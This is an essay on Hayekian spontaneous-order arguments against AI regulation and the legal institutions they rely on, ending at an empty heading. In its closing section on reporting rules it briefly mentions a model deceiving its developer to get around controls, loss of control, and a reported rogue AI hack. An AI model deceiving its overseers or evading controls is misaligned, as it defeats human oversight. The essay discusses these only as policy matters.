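# Spontaneous order arguments against AI regulation and the institutions they depend on

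## Spontaneous order and the legal rules it rests on

Spontaneous order is a social pattern that arises from many people's separate actions without anyone designing it. Languages, market prices and customary law are the usual examples. The idea goes back to eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers. Its best-known modern proponent is the economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), who used it mainly to argue against central economic planning. Some economists, lawyers and campaigners now use it to argue against regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They expect decentralized development, corrected by customers, competitors and courts, to make AI safe without a regulator. Hayek thought a spontaneous order needs a good deal of law before it will form, and this affects how much his theory supports their argument.

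### Order without a designer

Adam Ferguson, a philosopher in Edinburgh, supplied the standard wording for this idea in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). Nations, he wrote, stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In 1776, Adam Smith described an investor who thinks only of his own gain but is led by an "invisible hand" to promote an end he did not intend. Language is the easiest example to picture. English vocabulary and grammar developed over centuries, without anyone planning them, as speakers solved particular problems of communication and others copied what worked.

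Hayek turned this observation into a distinction between two kinds of order. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he defined order as a state of affairs in which someone who knows part of it can form correct expectations about the rest. In daily life, this means that people's plans fit together. A baker expects flour to arrive, a miller expects someone to buy it, and both are usually right. Someone can arrange this fit deliberately, as a general draws up a line of battle or a founder sets up a firm. Hayek called the result a made order, or *taxis* in Greek. The fit can also grow out of the way separate people respond to their own surroundings, and he called this a grown or spontaneous order, or *kosmos*. A made order serves its maker's purpose and can be only as complicated as its maker can keep in view. A spontaneous order can be more complicated than that, and it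 has no purpose of its own, though people use it for theirs.

The complexity of a spontaneous order limits control over its details. Hayek illustrates this with the school experiment in which iron filings arrange themselves over a magnet. The experimenter can predict the general shape of the curves but not where any one filing will lie. Made and spontaneous orders also coexist. Firms, universities and government agencies are made orders, and the spontaneous order is the pattern that forms among them and everybody else. A large company that plans its own research is therefore not a spontaneous order, however free the market around it is.

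### The knowledge problem

The facts needed to coordinate an economy are scattered among many people, and nobody can gather them in one place. Economists call this the knowledge problem, and Hayek's economic case for spontaneous order starts from it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he first supposes that one mind knows everyone's preferences, every resource and every technique. Finding the best use of the resources would then be a mathematical problem whose solution economists can describe. The marginal rate of substitution between any two goods (how much of one makes up for losing a little of the other) must be the same in all their uses, because wherever it differs, moving some of each good would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. But no mind has all those facts, so society faces a different problem.

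The missing knowledge is mostly mundane. Hayek's examples are the shipper who earns a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, the estate agent who knows of a passing opportunity, and the manager who knows that a certain machine stands idle. Such facts change daily. Statistics also lose them, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must make the decision. This solves only part of the problem, because that person still has to fit in with the rest of the economy and knows nothing about what is happening there.

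Spontaneous order also depends on prices. Hayek imagined that a new use for tin had appeared somewhere in the world, or that a source of tin had failed. Either event makes tin scarcer and raises its price. A manufacturer who uses tin does not need to know which event happened, or where, because the higher price is reason enough to use less. The few people who know of the new demand move tin towards it, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from elsewhere. The adjustment spreads to substitutes for tin, to substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly without anyone ordering them to, and perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek claimed only that people adjust in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly, and he thought the mechanism works less well as prices become more rigid.

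David Schmidtz and others, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, argue that a faster computer would not solve the planner's problem, because much of the information does not exist until buyers and sellers create it by making and refusing offers. The same article says the merit of markets lies in correction, since people in markets make mistakes all the time, suffer the consequences, learn and change course. But this correction depends on the people who make the decisions losing money when they fail. When the price of tin rises, tin users economize because they pay the higher price. If a smelter's fumes damage the farm next door and the smelter pays nothing, the price of tin does not reflect the damage, and neither the smelter nor its customers have a reason to respond.

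Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command the best scientific knowledge available, a point that people who quote the essay often leave out. He thought this was a small part of the economic problem, and he pointed out that somebody must still choose the experts. Even so, the knowledge problem is much more serious for an official who sets the price of tin than for one who tests whether a solvent is toxic.

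### Which rules produce an order

Hayek said explicitly that people acting freely do not always produce a beneficial order. The molecules of a gas move with perfect regularity and produce disorder. If everyone followed a rule of killing strangers on sight, or of running away from them, their behavior would be just as regular, but there would be no society. Even the ordinary wish for a higher income, he argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, gives a society only a vague kind of order, and certainly not a beneficial one by itself. People must also follow rules that forbid certain actions. They follow some of these out of habit or upbringing, but may have to be made to follow others, because each person would gain by breaking them even though everyone's plans depend on their being generally followed.

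Writers in this tradition draw the content of those rules from David Hume, Smith's friend. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume named three: the stability of possession, its transfer by consent, and the performance of promises. The tin example shows what each rule does. A manufacturer whose neighbour can seize the stockpile has no reason to economize on tin. If tin changes hands by force, no price can form, because nobody makes or refuses offers. Without binding promises, nobody can order next year's supply. Hume thought these rules had grown up gradually, as people discovered the advantage of keeping them. He also thought people tend to prefer a small gain now to a larger one later, so he expected any large society to need magistrates.

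Hayek called such rules "rules of just conduct", meaning general rules, equal for all, that protect property, enforce promises and forbid harm. *The Principles of a Liberal Social Order* (1966) contains his most compact statement of their role, which admirers often quote, including the political theorist Norman Barry in *Hayek's Theory of Spontaneous Order II* (1982). Hayek wrote that an order far more complex than any deliberate arrangement will form itself "under the enforcement of universal rules of just conduct" that protect a recognizable private domain for each individual. Because his claim includes enforcement, it does not imply that any order, let alone a good one, would form without it.

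He argued that an order can be spontaneous even if it rests entirely on rules that somebody wrote, because what people do under the rules depends on circumstances the rules' author never knew. So the fact that a legislature made a rule does not show that the rule is hostile to spontaneous order.

Hayek objected more narrowly to isolated commands that require particular people to do particular things. Each participant in a market has already weighed many considerations in choosing what to do. An authority that overrides one of those choices acts on different knowledge and for a different end, so it upsets arrangements it cannot see. He thought the proper way to improve a spontaneous order was to revise the general rules.

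### Evolved law and legislation

Hayek distinguished two kinds of law by their origin. The first, *nomos*, grows out of disputes. When two merchants quarrel over a late delivery, for example, a judge asks what each could reasonably have expected, given how people in the trade usually behave. The judge states the answer as a principle, and later judges refine it. Much of Roman civil law grew this way, as did English common law and the customs of the medieval ports and fairs. Because the judge looks for what anyone in the same position could have expected, the resulting rules serve no particular purpose and apply to an unknown number of future cases. The second kind, *thesis*, began as the instructions rulers used to organize their own governments, and legislatures only gradually acquired the power to change the rules of just conduct as well.

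He favored evolved law. He noted that groups of merchants had maintained common rules without a state, through opinion and by excluding those who broke them. But he still wanted a state with the power to legislate.

One reason was enforcement. Hayek thought society could conceivably exist without government if people followed the minimum of rules without being made to, but he judged that in most circumstances government is indispensable to make sure they do. He compared it to a factory's maintenance squad, which produces none of the goods but keeps the machinery running.

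Hayek's other reason was that evolved law can go wrong. Once judges have developed case law some distance in one direction, they often cannot turn back, even when the consequences are plainly bad. Case law also develops slowly, perhaps too slowly when wholly new circumstances require quick changes. A judge who sees that a different rule would be better cannot fairly apply it to people who acted under the old one, whereas a legislature can announce a rule before applying it. Judges may also come from one side of the disputes they decide. Hayek thought this had happened in the law between master and servant and between landlord and tenant, and that one party's views had also shaped the law between "organized business and its customers".

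The point about speed is the most awkward of these for a new technology. Judges make law by deciding disputes, so they can say little about a kind of harm until someone has suffered it and sued.

### The regulation Hayek allowed

*The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek's wartime attack on central planning, accepts several kinds of government regulation despite its reputation as a manifesto against government. In the third chapter, Hayek warns readers not to confuse opposition to planning with "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude". He writes that a government may prohibit certain poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use, limit working hours, and demand sanitary arrangements. These are all forms of advance regulation, meaning public rules that people must meet before or during an activity, as opposed to liability that courts impose after harm. Hayek called them fully compatible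 with competition, provided that they bind all producers equally and are not used to control prices or quantities indirectly. For him, the only remaining question was whether the benefits in the particular case exceed the social costs.

Hayek went further where one person's activity damages others. He wrote that private property works as it should only if owners bear the cost of the damage their property does. The smoke and noise of factories, deforestation and some methods of farming break that condition. Economists now call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the transaction causing them. Hayek saw that a factory cannot confine its smoke to neighbours who have agreed to put up with it for a price. It would have to find every household downwind, then negotiate and enforce an agreement with each. Economists call the costs of doing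 this transaction costs, and Ronald Coase later built his analysis of bargaining over harm around them. Hayek concluded that in such cases "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism", by which he meant direct regulation by authority.

Hayek argued just as firmly in the chapter that legal recognition of private property and freedom of contract is by no means enough, since much depends on how the law defines property in different things. He thought that bad corporate and patent law had already destroyed competition in many fields, and wrote that "in no system that could be rationally defended would the state just do nothing." Later in the book, in a passage about insurance and relief, he added that communities should undoubtedly act where they can mitigate disasters, such as earthquakes and floods, that individuals can neither guard against nor provide for.

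Sixteen years later, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek replaced the list with a test. It came from the rule of law, which he had earlier described as the principle that government is bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand". General rules that set conditions for everyone who engages in an activity pass the test. He gave the example of phosphorus matches, which poisoned the workers who made them. A government may ban their production or permit it only with certain precautions, and whether it should do so depends on a comparison of costs and gains that cannot be settled by a general principle. He took the same view of a ban on night work and of most factory legislation. Officials who enforce rules on building safety or high-tension electricity need some discretion, which the test allows as long as an independent court can check whether they applied a general rule. Licensing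 can also pass. Hayek thought it desirable that only people with certain qualities should sell poisons or firearms, as long as anyone who meets the published requirements can claim a licence in court.

A measure fails the test if it can work only by discriminating between people. Price and quantity controls are the main example, because an official who sets a price that differs from the market price must then decide who gets to buy. By the same reasoning, a permit that an official may refuse at will fails the test, but a safety standard can pass if it binds every producer.

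He remained wary of regulation. He wrote that rules about production methods would "probably" be wise only in exceptional cases, and that economists should presume against them. Such rules raise costs, people nearly always underestimate those costs, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. He had also come to put less weight on externalities. In a footnote to the 1960 book, he called them theoretically interesting but of little practical significance as grounds for special charges or subsidies, because governments can seldom measure the gap between private and social cost. As evidence he cited a late admission by Arthur Pigou, the economist who had done most to draw attention to that gap. He also grew more worried about licensing. After finishing the chapter, he read a study of American practice and added a note describing the spread of licences as a real threat to the country's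 economic development.

So a critic of regulation can fairly take from Hayek a presumption against new rules and a good account of their hidden drawbacks, but not a principle that forbids them. Stricter libertarians criticize him for this. Walter Block, in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, calls Hayek's support for laissez-faire capitalism "lukewarm, at best".

### Sternberg and order without law

A recent restatement of the theory gives law a much smaller role. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, published the philosopher Elaine Sternberg's *Spontaneous Order* in December 2025. The paper defines spontaneous order as "the unintended coordination of intentional action". Sternberg argues that such orders "prove that order does not require law". She also argues that they cannot be coercive, because they emerge from independent choices, and that they stop correcting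 themselves when anyone interferes with those choices. She concludes that government action is seldom necessary and often counterproductive, including on climate change, public health and economic growth.

Sternberg asks whether design can ever improve spontaneous orders, and answers that the character of such an order depends on the environment in which it develops. For the capitalist free market, that environment included well-defined and enforceable private property, freedom of contract and exchange, the rule of law and a supportive moral code. This list is close to Hayek's, and it is hard to reconcile with her paper's headline.

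The two statements are compatible if the first means only that some orders form without law. Language did, and Sternberg also points to the communities that Elinor Ostrom studied, which managed shared pastures and fisheries under their own rules. But a language needs no enforcement, because a speaker who invents private meanings for words merely fails to communicate. Someone who takes another's goods, or breaks a promise once the other side has performed, comes out ahead. Hayek's remark about rules that each person would gain by ignoring applies to theft and broken promises, and hardly at all to language. Market dealings largely offer this kind of gain, so we can learn little from the existence of language about whether a market can do without courts.

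Sternberg infers a presumption against regulation from the possibility of spontaneous order, and this inference has the same weakness. Spontaneous order shows that not every order needs a designer, but whether a satisfactory order will arise in a given field depends on that field's rules and conditions.

### Six conditions

Anyone who applies the spontaneous order argument to a new field, including AI, has to show that the conditions its mechanism needs exist there. Hayek stated the first three conditions below, and the last three are inferences from how his mechanism works, with some support in his texts.

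1. Property must be defined. People need to know what belongs to whom and what an owner may do with it. Hayek added that general formulas do not settle this: what suits movable goods may not suit land, where one owner's use affects the neighbours, and each new kind of asset can raise the question again.

2. Contracts must be enforceable. Hayek counted their enforcement among the minimum requirements of a market, along with the prevention of violence and fraud. He did not mean every contract. No modern state enforces them all, he observed, and he thought none should.

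3. Those who cause harm must be liable for it. This is Hayek's condition that owners suffer for the damage their property does to others. Where the law cannot achieve it, he accepted in 1944 that some method other than competition may have to take over.

4. The parties must be identifiable. Hayek never lists this, probably because in his examples it goes without saying. Yet a promise binds only if there is someone to hold to it, and a victim can sue only a defendant who can be found. Even merchants who rely on exclusion have to recognize the cheat when he comes back under another name.

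5. Feedback must be usable. For scarcity, this is Hayek's own point about prices. The extension to safety is an inference: news of a harm has to reach someone who can change the product, soon enough to matter, and that person must have a reason to act on it. A defect that shows itself only after ten years, or only to people who are not customers, may satisfy none of this.

6. Errors must be small enough to survive. Hayek described good rules as spreading because the groups that kept them did better than others, and a process like that needs survivors. Sternberg's examples show how much depends on the size of the mistake. AlphaZero, the program with which the AI company DeepMind mastered chess and Go, learned by playing millions of games against itself, and a lost game cost nothing. Cassava, a staple root that contains cyanide, was a harsher teacher. Groups that happened on safe ways of preparing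 it were more likely to live and pass the method on, while a bad recipe harmed only the people who ate from that pot. Had one bad recipe poisoned every group at the same time, there would have been nobody left to find the good one.

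## The argument that AI needs no regulator

Writers who apply Hayek's theory to AI usually start from the knowledge problem rather than from the conditions the theory depends on. They argue that since no official can know how AI will turn out, no official should regulate it. Most draw on the Austrian school of economics, the tradition of Ludwig von Mises and Hayek, which treats the market as a process of discovery by trial and error. Many add public choice theory, which explains what governments do by the incentives of the people in them.

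### Depp, the Daily Economy and Marinho

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group in Washington, has argued several times that AI needs no regulator. In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* (March 2026), he objects to the usual debate over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, because he thinks neither knows enough to do it. He argues that the most important uses and dangers of AI often stay unknown until people use it, so a fixed rule could lock in mistakes and stop the experiments that would expose them. In his view, AI companies already face market discipline, meaning pressure from rivals and from customers and investors who can take their business elsewhere. Depp concludes that the best system of governance is "the spontaneous order generated by millions of users making choices in the marketplace".

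Depp is blunter in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), where he asks whether government can regulate AI effectively and replies, "The answer is no." He argues that regulators do not know what AI should become, and that even if they did, politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control. In its summary of the article, the Committee for Justice added that Depp does not want AI to exist in a regulatory vacuum.

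The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* appeared in December 2025, when President Trump was preparing an order to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. It draws on the economic historian Robert Higgs to argue that regulation discourages innovation. Higgs blamed the collapse of private investment in the late 1930s on "regime uncertainty", meaning that business owners stopped investing because they no longer trusted the rules on property and contracts to stay the same. The essay then uses Hayek to explain what restrains innovation when government does not. In its hypothetical example, a teenager becomes obsessed with an AI avatar and suffers for it. The public protests, users stay or leave, and the company "must respond or perish". The essay calls this "regulation by consent, not compulsion", and leaves novel harms to the civil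 courts, which can build precedents from real cases.

*A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence"), by the Brazilian lawyer Rodrigo Saraiva Marinho (2025), replies to *Harms of AI* (2021), in which the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that unregulated AI could damage privacy, wages and democratic debate. Marinho's distinctive argument is based on AI's supply chain, in which miners extract lithium and cobalt, refiners and chipmakers process materials to nanometre precision, and other firms design processors, write software and run data centers. He borrows the idea from Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958), in which nobody alone knows how to make even a pencil, and infers that no authority could know enough to regulate AI.

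This inference is too quick. An inspector doesn't need to know how the Congo exports cobalt to test whether a finished model will help someone make a poison. Marinho's historical warning is about Brazil's informatics law, which in the 1980s reserved the home market for domestic computer firms and left buyers with obsolete machines. That is a good reason to distrust protectionism, but the law was not a safety rule. He also suggests that lightly regulated countries attract more AI investment, which may well be true but is not evidence about harm.

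### The argument as premises

The three versions overlap enough to set out as one argument:

1. The risks of AI are unknown until people use it.
2. Knowledge of those risks is scattered among developers, business customers, users and victims, and no agency can gather it.
3. Users and rival firms notice trouble and respond to it faster than an agency can.
4. A firm whose AI causes harm loses business, so it has a reason to fix the fault.
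5. Courts, applying existing law, deal with the harms that remain.
6. Regulation blocks this learning, because it freezes the understanding of the day and discourages experiments.
7. Therefore AI development without a regulator becomes safer, and safer than it would under one.

Many risks are unknown before a model is used, but not all. Depp acknowledges this in *Certified Uncertain* (September 2026), his fullest statement. He argues that no finite set of tests can show that a model will never misbehave, because it will meet unknown prompts, users, tools and software updates. That seems right, but he also calls testing essential because it uncovers dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities. If so, developers can find some risks before release, and ignorance of the others is no reason to object to a rule that requires developers to look.

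Ignorance also affects everybody, not just officials. If nobody can foresee a danger, customers cannot avoid the product that carries it and insurers cannot price it, so the first people to learn of it are the ones it hurts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly they are hurt, which none of the premises addresses. The argument depends on an unstated assumption that errors will stay small enough to survive.

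The claim about scattered knowledge, like Hayek's original, is a much stronger objection to an agency that plans products than to one that checks for specified hazards. Hospitals, banks and farmers know things about their own uses of AI that no agency could collect, which is a fair argument against detailed rules for every use.

The Daily Economy's teenager is a favorable case for the argument about lost business because the harm is visible, people can tell which product caused it, and the victim is a customer. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice may have no dealings with the company that made the voice software and may never learn its name. In *AI Term Sheets, Big Players, and the Market Process of AI Governance* (2026), Depp points instead to leading AI companies that restrained their own models before release without a government mandate, and he credits market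 discipline. But those companies also faced possible lawsuits and legislation, so it is unclear which pressure produced their restraint.

Whether regulation blocks learning depends on the rule. In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp admires drug factories for building quality into production instead of relying on testing finished batches, and he wants AI developers to copy the practice without the agency behind it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Yet by his own description, the FDA sets a legally enforceable minimum that requires manufacturers to control their processes and back them with evidence but lets them choose their own methods. This example counts against the general claim that public rules stop discovery. Drug approval, in which the agency decides whether a company may sell a product, is a much better example of what he fears.

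The conclusion can be read as a promise that AI will become safe or as a claim that markets will do better than regulation. Depp defends the second reading. He grants that users may not fully understand the risks and that firms may not bear the cost of every harm, but replies that "markets do not need to be perfect to outperform centralized regulation". That is true, but the comparison needs evidence about both sides. The knowledge problem gives only a reason to expect regulators to make mistakes, and doesn't show how those mistakes compare with the harms that markets leave unaddressed. Some advocates of market methods claim less. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei and colleagues (2025) want standardized disclosures about AI to strengthen market incentives, and say they do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

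### What these writers leave to the state

Adam Thierer, a well-known opponent of new AI rules, still supports some federal oversight. He works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and is the main proponent of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies by default and that government should step in mostly when it has evidence of harm. He contrasts an American "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one. Testifying at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to override state rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee the safety and security of those models, and said Congress could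 give both more authority and money. He was also open to new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

Thierer relies heavily on existing laws. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he said in answer to questions at the hearing that civil rights and consumer protection laws would be exempt from any federal override. Elsewhere he has listed deceptive-practices law, product-defect law, common-law remedies and the power to recall products. Regulatory agencies hold the power to order recalls, so he is relying on regulators too. He objects to a new regulator that acts in advance, but not in principle to existing ones that act on evidence.

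Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who now works at the Abundance Institute, takes a position close to Thierer's. He prefers case-by-case enforcement, in which an agency such as the FTC applies a general ban on unfair or deceptive conduct to one company's behavior at a time, much as a common-law court would. In a June 2026 statement to a House committee, Chilson (2026) cited an essay he and Thierer had written that month, whose title describes an "FDA for AI" as a bad outcome but not the worst one. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends general law and the courts against new technology-specific statutes on similar grounds.

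| Author | Leaves to the state | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Depp | Contract and property law, prosecution of hacking and theft, liability for fault, testing of AI that government itself buys, research and voluntary standards | Licences for models, strict liability for AI, official approval as a defense in court |
| The Daily Economy | Action against AI used in war or modified for crime, existing law on fraud and privacy, civil courts, a federal bar on state restrictions | A national AI standard, new powers for federal agencies |
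| Marinho | Protection of property, civil and criminal liability for actual damage | Broad preventive regulation, compulsory certification |
| Thierer | Existing consumer, civil rights and product law, federal oversight of frontier safety, possibly light federal rules | State rules for frontier models, state-mandated audits of AI for bias |
| Chilson | Case-by-case enforcement of general law, voluntary standards | Detailed rules or licences in advance |

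Everyone in the table would keep courts, and so depends on the property, contract and liability law that Hayek thought a market needs. Depp relies on more institutions than the title of his March essay suggests. He wants developers to write an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. Customers, auditors and insurers could then challenge it. He opposes letting government decide which general-purpose models may enter the market. One of his reasons, which deserves more attention, is that federal approval can take away a victim's right to sue, as the Supreme Court held for some medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

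Depp's view of liability fits badly with the rest of his argument. He rejects strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, because it could make developers insure risks they neither created nor controlled. He wants liability to depend on control, fault, causation, foreseeability and provable harm. But if the dangers of AI are unknown until people use it, as the argument from ignorance holds, the first victims of a new danger will struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen it. They will bear the loss themselves, and the developer will not learn from having to pay damages.

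### Whether the order will be a safe one

Even if the premises about knowledge and speed are true, and developers, customers and rivals adjust to one another so that an order forms, that order could still be dangerous. In 2009 libertarians argued, without reference to AI, about whether spontaneous order can serve as a standard for policy, after Timothy Sandefur, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, criticized that use of Hayek's idea. In *The Independent Review*, Sandefur accepted that spontaneous order helps to describe how institutions grow. He denied that it could show what is wrong with planning, and compared the attempt to telling a lion to spare an antelope for the good of evolution.

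He developed the case that December in an exchange in *Cato Unbound*, an online journal of the Cato Institute. Sandefur (2009) argued in *Unmade, Amoral Orders Composed of Made, Moral Orders?* that whether an order counts as spontaneous or made depends on how widely the observer looks. A chief executive seems to run a company by design, but answers to a board, which answers to shareholders, who answer to a stock market that responds to what millions of consumers buy. Viewed widely enough, any plan looks like one experiment in a larger order. A libertarian who dislikes a state-run health plan would then have to welcome it as one state's experiment.

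The same thing happens with AI laws. The Daily Economy essayist describes the confusing variety of state rules as "federalism working as intended", with the states as laboratories, but later asks Congress to bar the states from restricting AI development. The idea of spontaneous order doesn't settle which of these views to take.

Sandefur's other objection was moral. He argued that slavery grew out of custom without a central authority, while the abolitionists wanted to redesign society around a principle. Their opponents, including George Fitzhugh, defended slavery by appealing to the limits of human foresight. The history is more mixed than Sandefur allows, since colonial assemblies wrote much of the law of slavery, including Virginia's 1662 act that made a child's status follow the mother's. Still, no planner designed the custom or the trade, and their unplanned origin does not make them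 good.

The legal philosopher John Hasnas gave the most complete reply in *Four Solutions to Sandefur's Problems* (2009). He thought the two kinds of order were easy to tell apart, because a made order has a designated final decision-maker and a spontaneous order has none. He expected spontaneous legal orders to do better because bad rules cause conflicts that lead to lawsuits, which give judges a chance to try other rules. Good rules last because they cause fewer disputes. Legislators, he argued, are slow to admit mistakes and have lobbyists urging them to keep bad rules.

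Sandefur answered that unjust rules often keep their victims out of court. He cited nineteenth-century California, where, he wrote, judges barred Chinese people from the courts. In the best-known such decision, *People v. Hall* (1854), the court stretched a statute that barred Black and Native American people from testifying against white defendants so that it also barred Chinese witnesses. Legislators therefore share the blame, but the example still shows how a legal system can block the complaints that Hasnas expects to correct it.

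Hasnas has the stronger argument about the definition. A frontier developer, like any firm, is a made order by his test, and its decision to release or withhold a model is vulnerable to all the overconfidence and bad incentives that Austrian economists expect of planners.

On the moral question, Hasnas mostly agrees with Sandefur. He accepts that ethics needs a foundation outside social evolution, and defends spontaneous order because it promotes peaceful cooperation, not because it is spontaneous. He also writes that such an order is by nature "riddled with injustice at any point in time" and offers only gradual improvement. Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economics who took part in the exchange, suggested that Hayek might have been describing the world without recommending anything. Daniel Klein, in *Liberty between the Lines in a Modernist Age* (2009), thought Hayek was sometimes deliberately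 vague in order to reach readers whom open liberalism would have put off. None of these replies shows that the order that forms will be good.

For AI, then, the argument depends on usable feedback, which in Hasnas's account comes through lawsuits. His mechanism is supposed to improve rules over time, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety in the meantime. Although that matters little for a rule about late deliveries, it matters a great deal for a technology that might cause a disaster before anyone has corrected it.

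### Perverse emergent orders

Other scholars sympathetic to Hayek have studied spontaneous orders that leave people worse off. Virgil Storr and Nona Martin (2008), in *On Perverse Emergent Orders*, discuss two examples, negative belief systems and mobs. A more familiar example from economics is a bank run. Each depositor who hears a rumor does better to withdraw early, and each withdrawal makes the rumor more believable. The depositors respond quickly to local knowledge, as Hayek's tin users do, and together they can ruin a sound bank. Quick feedback makes the run worse because it rewards early withdrawal.

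Gus diZerega, a political theorist who had answered Sandefur in *The Independent Review*, would exclude many such cases by definition. He thought Sandefur had misunderstood spontaneous order by treating deliberate design as its opposite. In *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science* (2025), he reserves the term for orders in which everyone follows the same explicit procedures and gets a simple, standard signal of success, such as a price. Markets and science qualify, but the culture of the slave-owning South, language and the common law do not.

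This makes spontaneous orders more attractive but harder to use as an argument against regulation. Democracy is also a spontaneous order by diZerega's definition, with votes as its signal. He argues that a market cannot define the property rights that people exchange in it, so someone else has to decide, for instance, how much noise a neighbor may make. He mentions AI companies' unpaid use of other people's work as a current dispute of this kind. On his account, a democratic vote on what AI companies may do with other people's property defines rights that the market needs but cannot define itself.

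### An Austrian case for governing AI

In *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* (*Review of Austrian Economics*, 2025), Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison apply both halves of this literature to AI. Like Depp, they begin with how generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, grew through decentralized experiments, collaboration from below and changing norms. In their view, it has the adaptive qualities of a beneficial emergent order, or of a knowledge commons, a body of shared knowledge that a community manages under its own rules.

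Wood and his co-authors then consider how people use generative AI. Conspiracy networks, racist movements and violent militias are also emergent orders, and generative AI can strengthen them by making persuasive content cheaper to produce, spreading it further and reinforcing the patterns that sustain these groups. The same decentralized process can therefore improve the technology and support destructive movements. They conclude that governance has to protect the conditions for innovation while limiting AI's part in harmful orders. A general presumption against interference would protect innovation but wouldn't limit those harms.

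With the knowledge problem in mind, they favor soft law (standards and guidelines without legal force) and private governance (rules that firms, associations or communities make and enforce themselves). Both can draw on local knowledge and change faster than a statute. They place these inside a federal structure, which lets different governments try different approaches and limits how far any one mistake spreads. They disagree here with Thierer and the Daily Economy essayist, who want Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, though all of them distrust a single central planner.

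Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy. If a militia recruits with generated videos, market feedback will reward the tool that serves it best, because the militia is a customer and the people it threatens have no business to withdraw. Soft law may persuade a developer to refuse such customers, and private governance may help developers share what they know about them, but neither can compel a developer who wants the business. Refusal also does little once the militia can download a capable model and run it on its own computers.

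## What regulators, developers and markets know about AI

How much a regulator needs to know depends on what it is trying to do. Depp's objection that officials do not know what AI should become applies to central planning, which the American laws on frontier AI do not attempt. Officials can also prescribe the technical methods developers must use, or set a general limit on harm and let developers choose the methods. Planning takes far more knowledge than setting a limit, and writers who call AI regulation impossible tend to conflate the two.

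### Planning, prescribing methods and limiting harm

If a state planned the AI industry's output to reduce serious accidents, its officials would decide which products companies build, how many and for whom. They would need all the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could gather.

If the state prescribed methods instead, officials would tell developers how to train a model, filter its data or watch it for misbehavior. They would need to know less about customers but much more about engineering. Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that AI is so complex, opaque and fast-moving that governments find it almost impossible to specify in detail what developers should do. Drug companies can use established science to decide which risks to test for and how to run a trial, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Their red-teaming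 tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, keep changing with the models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, required developers of the largest models to share their red-teaming results but did not specify which tests to run.

A rule on reporting serious incidents requires much less of officials. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Officials do not have to know how the model works or what would have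 prevented the incident, because the developer supplies the facts. Members of the public can file reports too, which gives officials some of the knowledge scattered among users and victims.

SB 53 also lets companies choose their methods. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

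Someone still has to define an incident, and legislators can get the definition wrong. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or a loss of control over the model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in by an AI that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars can fall outside all of these. Brandon Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had missed a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought this was a mistake.

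European legislators made a different mistake. Reporting duties can alert regulators to dangers in models they cannot otherwise examine, but the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems and not for the general-purpose models underneath them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Both mistakes came from failing to foresee what would matter, so limiting harm does require some foresight. But legislators can correct both by changing a definition, without understanding the whole industry.

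*We can't regulate if we don't know*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, argues that nobody knows what AI will be useful for or what might go wrong with it, so "it's impossible for us to plan anything" and government should leave AI alone. This treats limiting harm as if it required planning, yet the institute would keep the general rules against killing, poisoning and libel. A legislature does not need to predict inventions to ban poisoning or to require AI developers to report deaths.

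### Knowledge that companies keep secret

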